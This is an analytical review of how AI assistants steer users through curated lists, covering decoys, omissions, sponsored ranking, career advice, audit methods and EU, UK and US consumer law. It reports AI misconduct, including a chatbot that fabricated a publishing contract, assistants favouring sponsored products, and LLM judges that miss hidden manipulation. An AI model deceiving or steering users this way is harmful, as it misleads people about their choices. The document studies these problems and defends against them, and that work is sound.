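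The composer of a list needs a reason for its selection, preferably one it could give to the user. For example, it might leave out twenty mediocre laptops because comparing them would take the user more effort than the likely gain justifies. It might also favor a laptop because it earns more from that sale, which is not a reason the user shares. Some composers will have both kinds of reason, and giving only the first would be truthful but could make a self-serving list look considerate.

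### Big decisions and ordinary ones

In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that these debates start too late because they assume that people already know what they want. Ji builds on the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's 2006 account of big decisions, such as choosing a career. On her account, these decisions transform the people who make them, are often impossible to reverse, and leave people thinking about the alternatives they gave up.

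Ullmann-Margalit distinguishes three ways into a new life. In *opting*, a person faces the transition and takes it up as their own. In *converting*, as Ji uses the term, a force that overrides their agency moves them to a new outlook. In *drifting*, they reach a new life through small steps without noticing that they are committing themselves. These distinctions don't depend on how things turn out, since someone can drift into a happy life or opt for a miserable one.

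Ji claims that AI systems can make conversion or drift look like opting. Suppose a student asks which career to pursue and gets a ranked list with a probability of success for each. The probabilities may be good estimates of whether the student will find a job, but they can't predict what it will be like to become a lawyer or a nurse, or whether the student will value that life, because living it may change what they value. The list makes this uncertainty look like something better data would reduce, when no forecast can remove it. A longer list wouldn't help, since the illusion can arise even with many options.

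The argument is plausible, but Ji's examples don't test it, because neither person in them was choosing from a curated list. In one, a security guard in Guangdong spent months discussing his poems with a chatbot, which promised him a 100,000-yuan publishing contract and sent him to a meeting that never took place. The offer was fabricated, and we don't need a new concept to explain why that harmed him. In the other, a student picks computer science because AI makes it look valuable, and AI then changes the market for junior programmers.

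Ji also accepts that families, teachers and markets have always shaped people's ambitions, but argues that AI differs because it compresses many slow, revisable influences into one fast and apparently finished path. This is an empirical claim, and the paper offers no measurements of it. The experiment with AI avatars gives some support to the idea that AI can change people's intentions about major decisions, but in that experiment the AI widened people's options by generating a third path.

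Ji limits the argument about the illusion of opting to rare, consequential decisions and grants that predictions can be useful in ordinary ones. Buying a laptop falls outside the argument because the buyer can usually return it and it won't change who they are. The illusion of opting therefore isn't a reason to distrust every shortlist.

Ordinary choices can still add up to a big one through drift. Suppose a student has six possible careers and asks an assistant every term for three suitable courses. The assistant bases each list on the student's past courses, and each term's choice closes off one career. After five terms, one career is left. Every list was sensible and the student chose freely from each, but they never decided on that career. An auditor who checked each list separately would find nothing wrong.

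Ji adds that the danger is greater for people with few trusted advisers and little room for error. An assistant's career list is one opinion among several for a student with well-informed parents, but it may be the only guidance another student gets. The point also applies to smaller decisions. Someone with no friend who knows about computers is less likely to hear about E and may find it harder to afford the 200-euro mistake.

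### Feeling in control

A person's feeling of agency may be a poor guide to whether a list is limiting them, which would make it harder for them to protect themselves. Xie and Qi tested 28 people on a feed of real posts from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. About 80% of the posts in each person's feed came from two or three categories, such as food and fashion.

Half of the participants had a chat panel that asked how it could help and then waited. The other half had an assistant that began by describing their feed and how they used it, for example that 75% of the posts were about food and fashion and that they tended to pause on travel posts. The assistant then offered three or four clickable directions and a box for typing their own, asked at most one follow-up question, and gradually mixed new posts into the feed.

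| | Chat panel that waits | Assistant that offers options |
|---|---|---|
| Felt agency, from 1 to 7 | 4.07 | 5.43 |
| Perceived control, from 1 to 7 | 4.89 | 5.14 |
| Categories explored | 4.1 | 7.4 |

The people who received options felt more agency, although the AI had started the conversation and written them. In the first round, 13 of the 14 used only those options and typed nothing. One participant compared the options to the menu at a restaurant you have never been to. Such a menu helps you choose, but it also influences what you order.

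The difference in perceived control was not statistically significant. With 14 people in each group, the options could have had any effect from lowering perceived control by about half a point to raising it by one point, so the study can't rule out a moderate change in either direction.

People with the options explored more categories, so their stronger feeling of agency may have been accurate. Only half of the other group opened the chat panel in the first five minutes, and four people said they hadn't known what to write. Options can also be a first step towards a person's own request. Of the nine people who went on to a third round with the assistant, four switched to typing.

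The study also can't isolate the effect of the options, because the assistant described the feed and started the conversation too. One of the three statements in the agency scale was about understanding why the system recommended something. An assistant that explains what it has noticed should score well on that statement even if its options are narrow. Each person used the assistant in only one session, so some of the enthusiasm may have been due to novelty.

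The study shows that people can feel more agency while choosing almost entirely from alternatives that an AI wrote. Researchers could test whether people can tell a wide list from a narrow one by giving everyone the same assistant, but drawing one group's options from all the categories and the other group's from three that the platform wants to promote. If both groups felt equally in control, a high rating for felt agency would not be evidence that a platform's lists were fair.

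## What makes a curated list steer less?

People can feel in control while choosing from a narrow list, so a remedy has to do more than make them feel involved. It also has to match the problem, because a habit that helps someone ignore the decoy D won't reveal laptop E, which the assistant never showed.

### Deciding before looking

The simplest protection is to set criteria before seeing any options. If the user decides in advance that an hour of battery life is worth 50 euros, A and B are each worth −200 euros whatever else is on the list. D can't make B's extra cost seem smaller, and the 1,300-euro laptop C can't make B look like a sensible compromise. The user is still indifferent between A and B, but could choose between them by tossing a coin.

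The best evidence for this comes from AI agents rather than people. In the simulated marketplaces, GPT-5.6 Sol did far better with software that made it write down the user's requirements first, though the software's decision-checking tool may explain some of the improvement.

Judging laptops one at a time should also weaken decoys and extremes, since both work through comparison. When Rajput and colleagues had a model judge options separately, the other options barely affected its judgments, but its accuracy fell. People might also become less accurate, because it is hard to tell whether 14 hours of battery life is a lot without something to compare it with.

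Neither habit shows people what a list has left out. Someone with a clear formula would recognise E as a bargain, but only if they found it outside the list.

### Regret and accountability

Thinking about regret may also protect people from decoys. Connolly, Reb and Kausel (2013), in *Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect*, asked 62 business students to choose among three imaginary jobs. One scored 83 out of 100 for interesting work and 34 out of 50 for promotion prospects, and another scored 74 and 43. The third was a decoy, with the same promotion prospects as one of these jobs but slightly duller work.

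Some students first read a short warning that they might dislike the job and wish they had picked another. Of these 39 students, 61.5% chose the target, compared with 87% of the 23 who read no warning, and nobody chose the decoy.

Connolly and colleagues conclude that the warning eliminated the decoy effect, because 61.5% is not significantly above the 50% they would expect with no decoy effect. But with only 39 students, the true share could be from about 46% to 77%. A share of 61.5% would still be a larger decoy effect than the average in 1982. The experiment is better evidence that the warning weakened the effect than that it eliminated it.

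A second experiment with 242 people found the same pattern for another personal choice and for a prediction task. To test accountability, the researchers told some participants that they would have to justify their decision to others. This didn't reduce the decoy effect and may have strengthened it. Connolly and colleagues suggest that "it was clearly better than one of the others" is a good enough reason to give other people, but doesn't satisfy someone who imagines living with the result. If so, making an employee explain a laptop purchase to a manager is a poor safeguard against decoys.

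FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat the work of Connolly and colleagues, with a mixed outcome. *Revisiting the decoy effect* (Xiao, Zeng and Feldman, 2020) reports that attempt, which also covered Ariely and Wallsten's 1995 study, and the team called the replication partly successful. An assistant could add a regret warning with almost no effort, but nobody should rely on it as the main protection.

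The warning may not work against extreme options. Connolly and Reb, in *Regret aversion in reason-based choice*, found that thinking about regret influences some choice effects differently from others. Many people would probably still defend choosing the middle option after imagining regret. With omissions, the warning helps only if it makes people look beyond the list. Connolly and colleagues cite an experiment in which thoughts of regret led people to search for more information, but someone who only rereads the descriptions of A and B won't find E.

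### Pausing when there is a real choice

Some agents act for the user without showing a list. In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) had four blind and low-vision people use such an agent on everyday websites for a week. When one participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water, the agent picked one of several at the same price without mentioning the other flavours or their ratings.

Of the 576 requests that the websites could fulfil, 75 had several valid answers, and the agent chose one by itself. In interviews about a sample of unclear requests, participants had been unaware of the alternatives 95% of the time.

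Morae is an agent designed to pause in these situations. At each step, the underlying model generates questions about the request, such as whether several products fit it, and answers them. What happens next depends on the answers:

- If nothing is unclear, the agent continues.
- If something is unclear but the agent knows too little about the options, it gathers more details.
- If something is unclear and it has enough details, it pauses and shows the options and how they differ.

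On 256 test tasks, half of which needed a pause, Morae made 69.8% of the pauses it should have, and 59.7% of its pauses were correct. For OpenAI's Operator, the strongest agent in the comparison, those figures were 59.1% and 58.7%. But Morae completed only 44.8% of the tasks that needed no pause, while Operator completed 55.5%.

Ten other blind and low-vision people then tried Morae, Operator and TaxyAI, the open-source agent on which Morae is built.

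| Average result | TaxyAI | Operator | Morae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the person's preferences | 1.92 | 2.98 | 4.03 |
| Tasks completed | 2.60 | 3.90 | 5.50 |
| Entropy of choices (higher means more varied) | 0.22 | 0.86 | 1.58 |
| Time in seconds | 56 | 87 | 129 |

If the entropy uses base-2 logarithms, 1.58 corresponds to an even split among three options, and 0.22 to about 96% of people ending up with the same option out of two. Random choices would also score highly, so variety isn't a benefit in itself, and the first row matters more.

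Dividing the first row by the second gives about 0.74, 0.76 and 0.73 matching choices per completed task. Morae's advantage may come from completing more tasks rather than from making better choices in each one, although a task can also fail because the agent didn't ask the user. Morae also gave spoken and other audible feedback that suited screen-reader users, while Operator showed its progress as streamed images. The results support Morae's design as a whole but don't isolate the effect of pausing.

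A pause corrects the agent's omissions, but it can't add products that the website left out. It may also expose the user to steering they would otherwise have avoided. For example, a user might see D only because their agent paused to show them the laptop options instead of buying one for them.

### Saying what was left out

An assistant could explain how it made its list, for example by saying that it compared 23 laptops from three shops and left out any over 1,000 euros. The user could then object to the price limit or ask it to search more shops. But the assistant can't report an exclusion it doesn't know about. If a manufacturer forgot to submit a product's data, an honest explanation would still omit that product.

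A "Sponsored" label reveals even less, because it shows that someone profits from B but not that a better laptop exists. It can help with omissions only by prompting the user to search. If finding a better laptop would gain the user 200 euros and searching costs 40, the search is worthwhile only if the chance of finding one is above 20%. A label that raised the user's estimate from 10% to 30% would therefore be enough to justify searching. Labels made no clear difference in the book experiment, but the researchers had asked people not to look up the books elsewhere, so it didn't test whether labels help by prompting a search.

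A button that shows more laptops would make searching easier. If reading another page takes 2 euros' worth of attention, reading it is worthwhile even if the chance of finding a laptop like E is only slightly above 1%. But the extra laptops must come from sources beyond the one that lacked E, and people have to press the button. In Xie and Qi's study, almost everyone kept to the suggested directions at first.

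### Helping users work out what they want

Setting criteria in advance assumes that people know what matters to them. Someone buying hiking boots for the first time may not know that tread depth affects where they can walk safely, so asking which depth they prefer doesn't help. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that agents should therefore help people form preferences, in addition to eliciting them.

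They borrow a distinction from economics between three kinds of product feature, and match each to something the agent can do:

| Kind of feature | What the user needs | Possible laptop example |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A question | Price |
| Experience | Examples to react to | The look of the case |
| Credence | An explanation | How the battery ages |

In a study of 25 people shopping for an imaginary sweater, nobody could answer questions about all ten features without help. People stated a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. The study counted any written preference as a success, so it doesn't show that these preferences were stable or led to better purchases.

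The team also built a benchmark with simulated users who start out aware of only some of their preferences. An agent talks to the user for up to five turns and recommends five items, and the user picks one. None of the five models tested got the user to the right item more than 56% of the time in any of the three product areas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.3% when it received all the preferences at the start but 27.6% when it had to help the user discover them. Some agents recommended the right item but described it too poorly for the user to recognise it.

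This approach is a good defense against Li's slanted questions, which steered simulated shoppers by never mentioning the attribute the shoppers cared about most. It may also help against decoys and extremes, because a user who has worked out what an hour of battery life is worth relies less on comparing the listed options with each other.

But it also gives the composer another way to steer. An assistant that explains battery life by showing B beside C might make 14 hours seem normal. The benchmark can't detect this, because each simulated user has a fixed target item, and learning about a feature always reveals the correct preference. A real shopper's preference could depend on which examples the assistant chooses.

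### Training a model to include more views

For political and moral questions, developers can train models to present more viewpoints. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, generated several answers to each question, scored them, and adjusted the model to make the better answers more likely. Slightly simplified, the score was

reward = 1.5 × coverage + 0.3 × distinctness + up to 0.2 for format,

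where distinctness is the share of the answer's views that don't repeat one another.

In the congestion charge example, the assistant listed three of the five surveyed views and added an idea about volunteer work. If all four are distinct and the format is perfect, its reward is 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.4. Replacing the volunteer work with the missing view about buses would raise the reward to 1.7. Deleting the volunteer work would leave it at 1.4, because the formula doesn't reward validity. A model could add ten more views that nobody holds without lowering its reward, as long as they were all different.

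The distinctness term was still useful. Without it, answers kept getting longer during training and repeated themselves more, but they matched the reference views no better.

| Model | Match with reference views in the team's own data | Score on an adapted OvertonBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked for many views | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B after training, not asked | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for many views | 39.2 | 0.441 |

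Training improved this small model on both measures. It beat GPT-5.4 on data like its training data but not on the outside benchmark, so part of its lead may come from learning how views are worded in that dataset.

The method also relies on automated judgment almost throughout. A similarity model determined which views matched during training, and other AI models scored the results. An AI model also generated the original reference views, which people then reviewed. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that these views may favour majority groups. The model being trained can't earn a reward for a view that neither the AI nor the reviewers included.

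### Removing one option at a time

An auditor can test for decoys by removing each option in turn and checking whether choices among the rest change as expected. Suppose the auditor randomly assigns users to four lists, keeping the descriptions of laptops A, B and D the same throughout. The table gives invented shares. Its last column shows the shares predicted from the full list if the removed laptop had no effect on the odds between the other two.

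| Removed | A | B | D | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38% | 58% | 4% | – |
| D | 50% | 50% | – | A 40%, B 60% |
| A | – | 94% | 6% | B 94%, D 6% |
| B | 90% | – | 10% | A 90%, D 10% |

Removing A or B gives the predicted result, but removing D lowers B's share from 58% to 50%, even though B then has one fewer competitor. This violates regularity and shows that D had been raising B's share. By the earlier rule of thumb, detecting an 8-point change would take about 625 people per list.

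The same test can measure the effect of an extreme option such as C. A change in the odds between A and B doesn't always mean that something is wrong, since removing a second copy of A in another colour would also change them. The test can also miss decoys when the list contains two similar ones and either is enough to favour B. Removing one then changes nothing, so the auditor should also remove both together.

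Auditors can run the test on a model by changing the products it receives and recording which ones it shortlists. But the test can't detect omissions, because it works by removing E from the list, which is only possible if E was there.

### Gathering a second list

To find omissions, the auditor needs a set of products gathered without the assistant. The auditor should first write down the request and the selection criteria, then search shops and manufacturers directly. If they find E but the assistant lists only A and B, the assistant has omitted E. Repeating this for many requests would show how often the assistant leaves out something important. For a political question, the auditor would calculate coverage instead.

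The second set is incomplete too, but two people who search separately can estimate how much they both missed. If one finds 40 suitable laptops, the other finds 50, and 20 appear in both sets, a standard estimate of the total is

40 × 50 / 20 = 100.

Together they have found 70, so about 30 are probably missing. The estimate will be too low if both searched the same popular websites, because their sets will overlap too much. For the same reason, an auditor who uses the assistant's own product data may also miss E.

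### Looking for hidden intentions

It would be cheaper to have an AI model read the assistant's replies and flag the manipulative ones. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) tested this on ten kinds of hidden intention. Its definition of commercial manipulation includes decoys, but the replies used to test for it promoted a brand, either Mercedes cars or Lenovo laptops.

Half of the test replies contained a hidden intention. When GPT-5.4 had to look for any kind of manipulation, it caught 86.5% of the commercial cases but also flagged 26.5% of the innocent replies. The share of its flags that are correct depends on how common manipulation is:

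correct flags = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p)),

where p is the share of replies that are manipulative, s the share of those that the judge flags, and f the share of innocent replies that it flags. If half of the replies are manipulative, 77% of the flags are correct. If only 1% are, then among 10,000 replies the judge flags about 87 manipulative ones and 2,624 innocent ones, so only 3% of its flags are correct. For half of the flags to be correct, it would have to flag fewer than 0.9% of innocent replies.

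Telling GPT-5.4 to look specifically for commercial manipulation reduced false alarms to 17.5%, but it missed 51% of the real cases. Across all ten kinds of manipulation, when neither model was told what to look for, GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms than the older GPT-4.1 but missed more of the manipulative replies (27% compared with 20%). Newer models may do better, but this comparison gives no reason to assume so.

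Decoys and omissions are probably harder to catch than brand promotion, because the text may contain nothing suspicious: a reply can list A, B and D accurately without praising any of them. The removal test can still show that including D leads more users to choose B, because it compares choices across many users, so nobody has to recognise intent in a single reply. Srivastav and colleagues likewise suggest that audits of many interactions could supplement judges that read one reply at a time.

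## What does the law require of whoever composes the list?

In the early 1980s, US travel agents looked up flights on computer reservation systems owned by airlines, such as American Airlines' Sabre and United's Apollo. According to the law firm Sheppard Mullin, the government learned that the owners were biasing the displays in favour of their own flights.

The owners could put their rivals' flights at a disadvantage by listing them lower, without deleting them. Thomas Petzinger's history of the industry, *Hard Landing*, reports that agents picked the flight on the first line more than half the time and one from the first screen about nine times in ten. Those figures don't isolate the effect of order, because the first flight was sometimes the best one, but they show why the owners cared about it.

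The Civil Aeronautics Board adopted rules against the practice in 1984. An appeals court upheld them in 1985, and the Department of Transportation readopted them with some changes in 1992, according to the Federal Register (2004). A system had to apply the same criteria to every airline. It could order flights by price, departure time or journey time, but not by anything that directly or indirectly reflected which airline ran the flight. A similar rule for AI assistants would let them rank laptops by price or battery life but not by manufacturer.

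Even criteria that apply to everyone can favour some sellers. Some airline reservation displays listed connections on a single airline ahead of connections between two airlines, which helped large airlines because they could offer more connections of their own. The Department of Transportation's *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997) therefore required each system to offer at least one display without this preference.

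The effect of the rules is hard to measure because they applied to all airline-owned systems at once, which left no comparison group. Agents also kept booking a disproportionate share of flights on the airline that owned the system they used, known as the halo effect. Neutral screens evidently didn't remove every advantage of ownership, though some of the halo effect may have come from commissions or from agents' relationships with the airline.

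By 2004, US airlines had sold their stakes in the reservations systems and travellers could book online. The Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) ended most of the rules that January and kept the ban on display bias only until 31 July. In 2016 the department adopted a weaker rule, which prohibits only undisclosed bias in flight displays.

### What EU law already covers

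For shopping, the most important EU law is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Since May 2022 it has banned search results that don't clearly disclose advertising or payment for higher ranking. It defines ranking as the relative prominence a trader gives to products, whatever technology is used, so the ban should cover a chatbot's reply to a request for laptop recommendations.

The payment can be indirect. A higher commission in return for a better position counts, but an ordinary listing fee doesn't. This distinction is awkward for short lists. If an assistant shows two laptops out of 300, a fee for inclusion buys a place in the top two, even if it is a listing fee under the contract.

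A service that lets consumers search the offers of several traders must explain the main factors behind its ranking and their relative importance. An assistant could comply by stating that it ranks laptops by price and reviews, without saying which laptops it left out.

The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls the EU's newer digital laws narrow by design. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems, and any options for changing them, in their terms and conditions.

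Both articles apply to services that store information from users and spread it to the public, such as marketplaces and social networks. A chatbot that writes an answer for one person fits this definition poorly, and a shop that sells only its own goods doesn't meet it. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) points out that Article 25 also excludes practices that the consumer directive covers. Article 25 therefore adds little protection for someone buying a laptop.

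The AI Act does cover chatbots. Since February 2025, its Article 5 has prohibited an AI system if all of these conditions hold:

- it uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques
- their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision
- people therefore make a decision they would not otherwise have made
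- the decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm

The last condition excludes most shopping lists. Someone who buys B because they never saw E loses 200 euros, which probably isn't significant harm. A list that deceptively steered someone in financial trouble towards payday loans would be more likely to meet the threshold.

### When the composer sells one of the options

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google 2.42 billion euros for favouring its own comparison-shopping service. Google showed that service in a prominent box with pictures, and rival services as ordinary links that its algorithms could push down the page. The Commission found that the ten results on the first page received about 95% of clicks, while the first result on the second page received about 1%. It also found that moving the top result to third place cut its clicks by about half, which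 is better evidence about the effect of order than the reservation systems' booking figures.

The EU's Court of Justice upheld the fine in September 2024. But the court stressed that a dominant company doesn't break competition law merely by treating its own products better than its rivals'. That depends on the circumstances, which here included Google's dominance in search and how much the rival services depended on its traffic.

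The Digital Markets Act makes such cases easier to bring against companies that the Commission has designated as *gatekeepers*. Article 6(5) bars a gatekeeper from favouring its own products or services in ranking, or in the related indexing and crawling, and requires it to use fair and non-discriminatory ranking conditions. The act's definition of ranking applies even when a service presents only one result, so a gatekeeper can't avoid the rule by removing rivals from the list instead of moving them down.

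But the rule covers only the services named in each designation. The first gatekeepers, designated in September 2023, were Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft, so the rule didn't cover OpenAI. It also isn't aimed at an assistant that favours a sponsor's laptop but sells no laptops of its own.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the consumer directive with a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. The proposal, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), would keep the existing rules on misleading actions and omissions and add new ones for digital markets. In early December it still had to pass through the EU's legislative procedure, according to Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), and it would apply only 12 months after entering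 into force.

Article 10 would extend a ban like the one in Article 25 of the Digital Services Act to every trader with an online interface. An annex lists ten designs that would be unfair in all circumstances. One, according to CIOtrends' *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, is giving the impression that consumers have no option besides the highlighted one. An assistant that called B "the only laptop that meets your needs" while E was on sale might break this rule, but one that listed A and B without comment probably wouldn't.

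Under Article 26, consumers first using an AI agent that can conclude contracts would choose whether to confirm every purchase, only some purchases or none. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest involving the merchant, the agent would have to disclose this and get confirmation whatever the consumer chose. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) observes that an agent funded by subscriptions could buy on its own, while one funded by commissions would have to ask for confirmation of each conflicted purchase.

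This is stronger than a label because the purchase can't go ahead until the consumer agrees. But many people may simply confirm, since labels made no clear difference in the book experiment.

Lawyers also disagree about the scope of Article 26. CIOtrends reports doubts about whether a commission that a merchant pays after a sale counts as payment "for proposing" the contract. William Fry thinks a retailer's own assistant may always have a conflict of interest, in which case it could never buy from the retailer's catalogue without asking. An assistant that only recommends laptops and links to shops may fall outside the article, because the definition requires software that can take actions with legal effects.

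The proposal also doesn't address merchants who manipulate the agent instead of the person. For example, B's manufacturer could launch the decoy D so that agents pick B more often. According to William Fry, the general rules might apply to manipulated agents only if an agent's decision counts as the consumer's own. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) likewise leaves open whether the proposal would protect consumers well where AI agents are involved.

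### The United Kingdom and the United States

*Online Choice Architecture*, a 2022 discussion paper from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, describes 21 practices that can harm consumers or competition, including ranking, defaults, and "choice overload and decoys". The paper isn't law, so to act against a particular decoy, the authority would have to show that it broke the general rules on unfair practices in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Since April 2025, the authority has been able to decide such cases without going to court and to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

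In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mainly on a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. Its Endorsement Guides call for clear disclosure of connections between an endorser and a seller that would affect how people judge the endorsement. In 2013 its staff told search companies to distinguish paid results from other results and said a voice assistant should make that disclosure aloud. An FTC staff attorney applied the same principle to generative AI in a 2023 blog post. These documents explain how the agency or its staff reads the law and don't create new offences.

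The FTC has acted on this principle against a conventional website. LendEDU, which compared student loans and other financial products, told visitors that payments didn't affect its rankings. The FTC alleged that LendEDU sold higher positions, and the company agreed to pay $350,000 in 2020. The agency's 2022 staff report on dark patterns also discusses comparison sites that claim to be neutral but rank companies by what they pay. Most of the report's other examples, such as hidden fees and hard-to-cancel subscriptions, don't involve how a list is composed.

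The US government has set conditions for political lists as a customer. A July 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Under the order, developers may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to write these principles into contracts.

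These rules don't apply to a developer's sales to the public. They also concern intentional slant, but a model could leave "improve the buses first" out of a list of views on a congestion charge because the idea was rare in its training data. The order sets no minimum for coverage.

### Three lists

In the first list, the assistant shows laptops A and B, and B's manufacturer has secretly paid for its place. The second list adds the decoy D, a real laptop with an accurate description. The third shows only A and B, although E is available, and nobody has paid. The table shows how the main rules would probably apply.

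| Rule | Undisclosed payment | Real decoy | Unpaid omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU consumer directive | Banned | Possibly, with proof that it distorts choices | Probably not, unless the assistant makes a misleading claim |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Probably not, because the harm is too small | Probably not | Probably not |
| Digital Markets Act | Only for a gatekeeper's designated service | Only if the gatekeeper uses D to favour its own product | Yes, if a gatekeeper's designated service hides E to favour its own product |
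| Proposed Article 26 | Disclosure and confirmation, if the assistant can buy | Only with a payment or conflict of interest | Only with a payment or conflict of interest |
| FTC's general ban | Covered as deception | Probably not | Probably not, unless the assistant makes a misleading claim |

The decoy is the hardest case. The assistant states no falsehood and hides no product, so an EU authority would have to use the directive's general clause. It would need to show that adding D fell short of professional diligence and was likely to materially distort the average consumer's choices. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions, which supports the authority's case. The evidence on decoys doesn't help much, since the field studies found little or no effect. A removal test on the assistant's own users would be better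 evidence. Article 34 of the proposed act would help the authority get the data by letting courts and authorities order companies to disclose how an online practice works.

US law is even less likely to cover the decoy. Deception requires something misleading, and unfairness requires a substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid. A user can avoid D's influence by comparing D with B.

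The omission harms the user most, but the law regulates it least. No general rule requires an assistant to show every good laptop, and such a rule would be unworkable. The assistant's claims about its list can still create liability. For example, "I compared every laptop on the market" is misleading if E was missing from the data. "Here are two laptops" commits the assistant to very little, so a composer can reduce its legal risk by promising less, without improving the list.

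The 1984 airline rules instead restricted the criteria a system could use, whether or not anyone had paid or deceived anyone. A similar rule for assistants would stop a developer from leaving out E because of who makes it. It wouldn't ban accidental omissions, though it could require the developer to apply the same data requirements to every manufacturer.

E's manufacturer is the party most likely to sue over an omission. EU consumer law lets competitors sue, and the proposed act would keep that route, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026). The manufacturer would still have to show that the omission was unlawful.

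Neither the Google nor the LendEDU case involved an AI assistant. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity over its Comet shopping agent did, but it was a private dispute about whether the agent could access Amazon's site. William Fry reports that a US appeals court lifted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity in 2026, holding that the user who directs the agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems. The ruling concerned computer access law, so it didn't settle what Perplexity owes users when its agent picks which products to show them.
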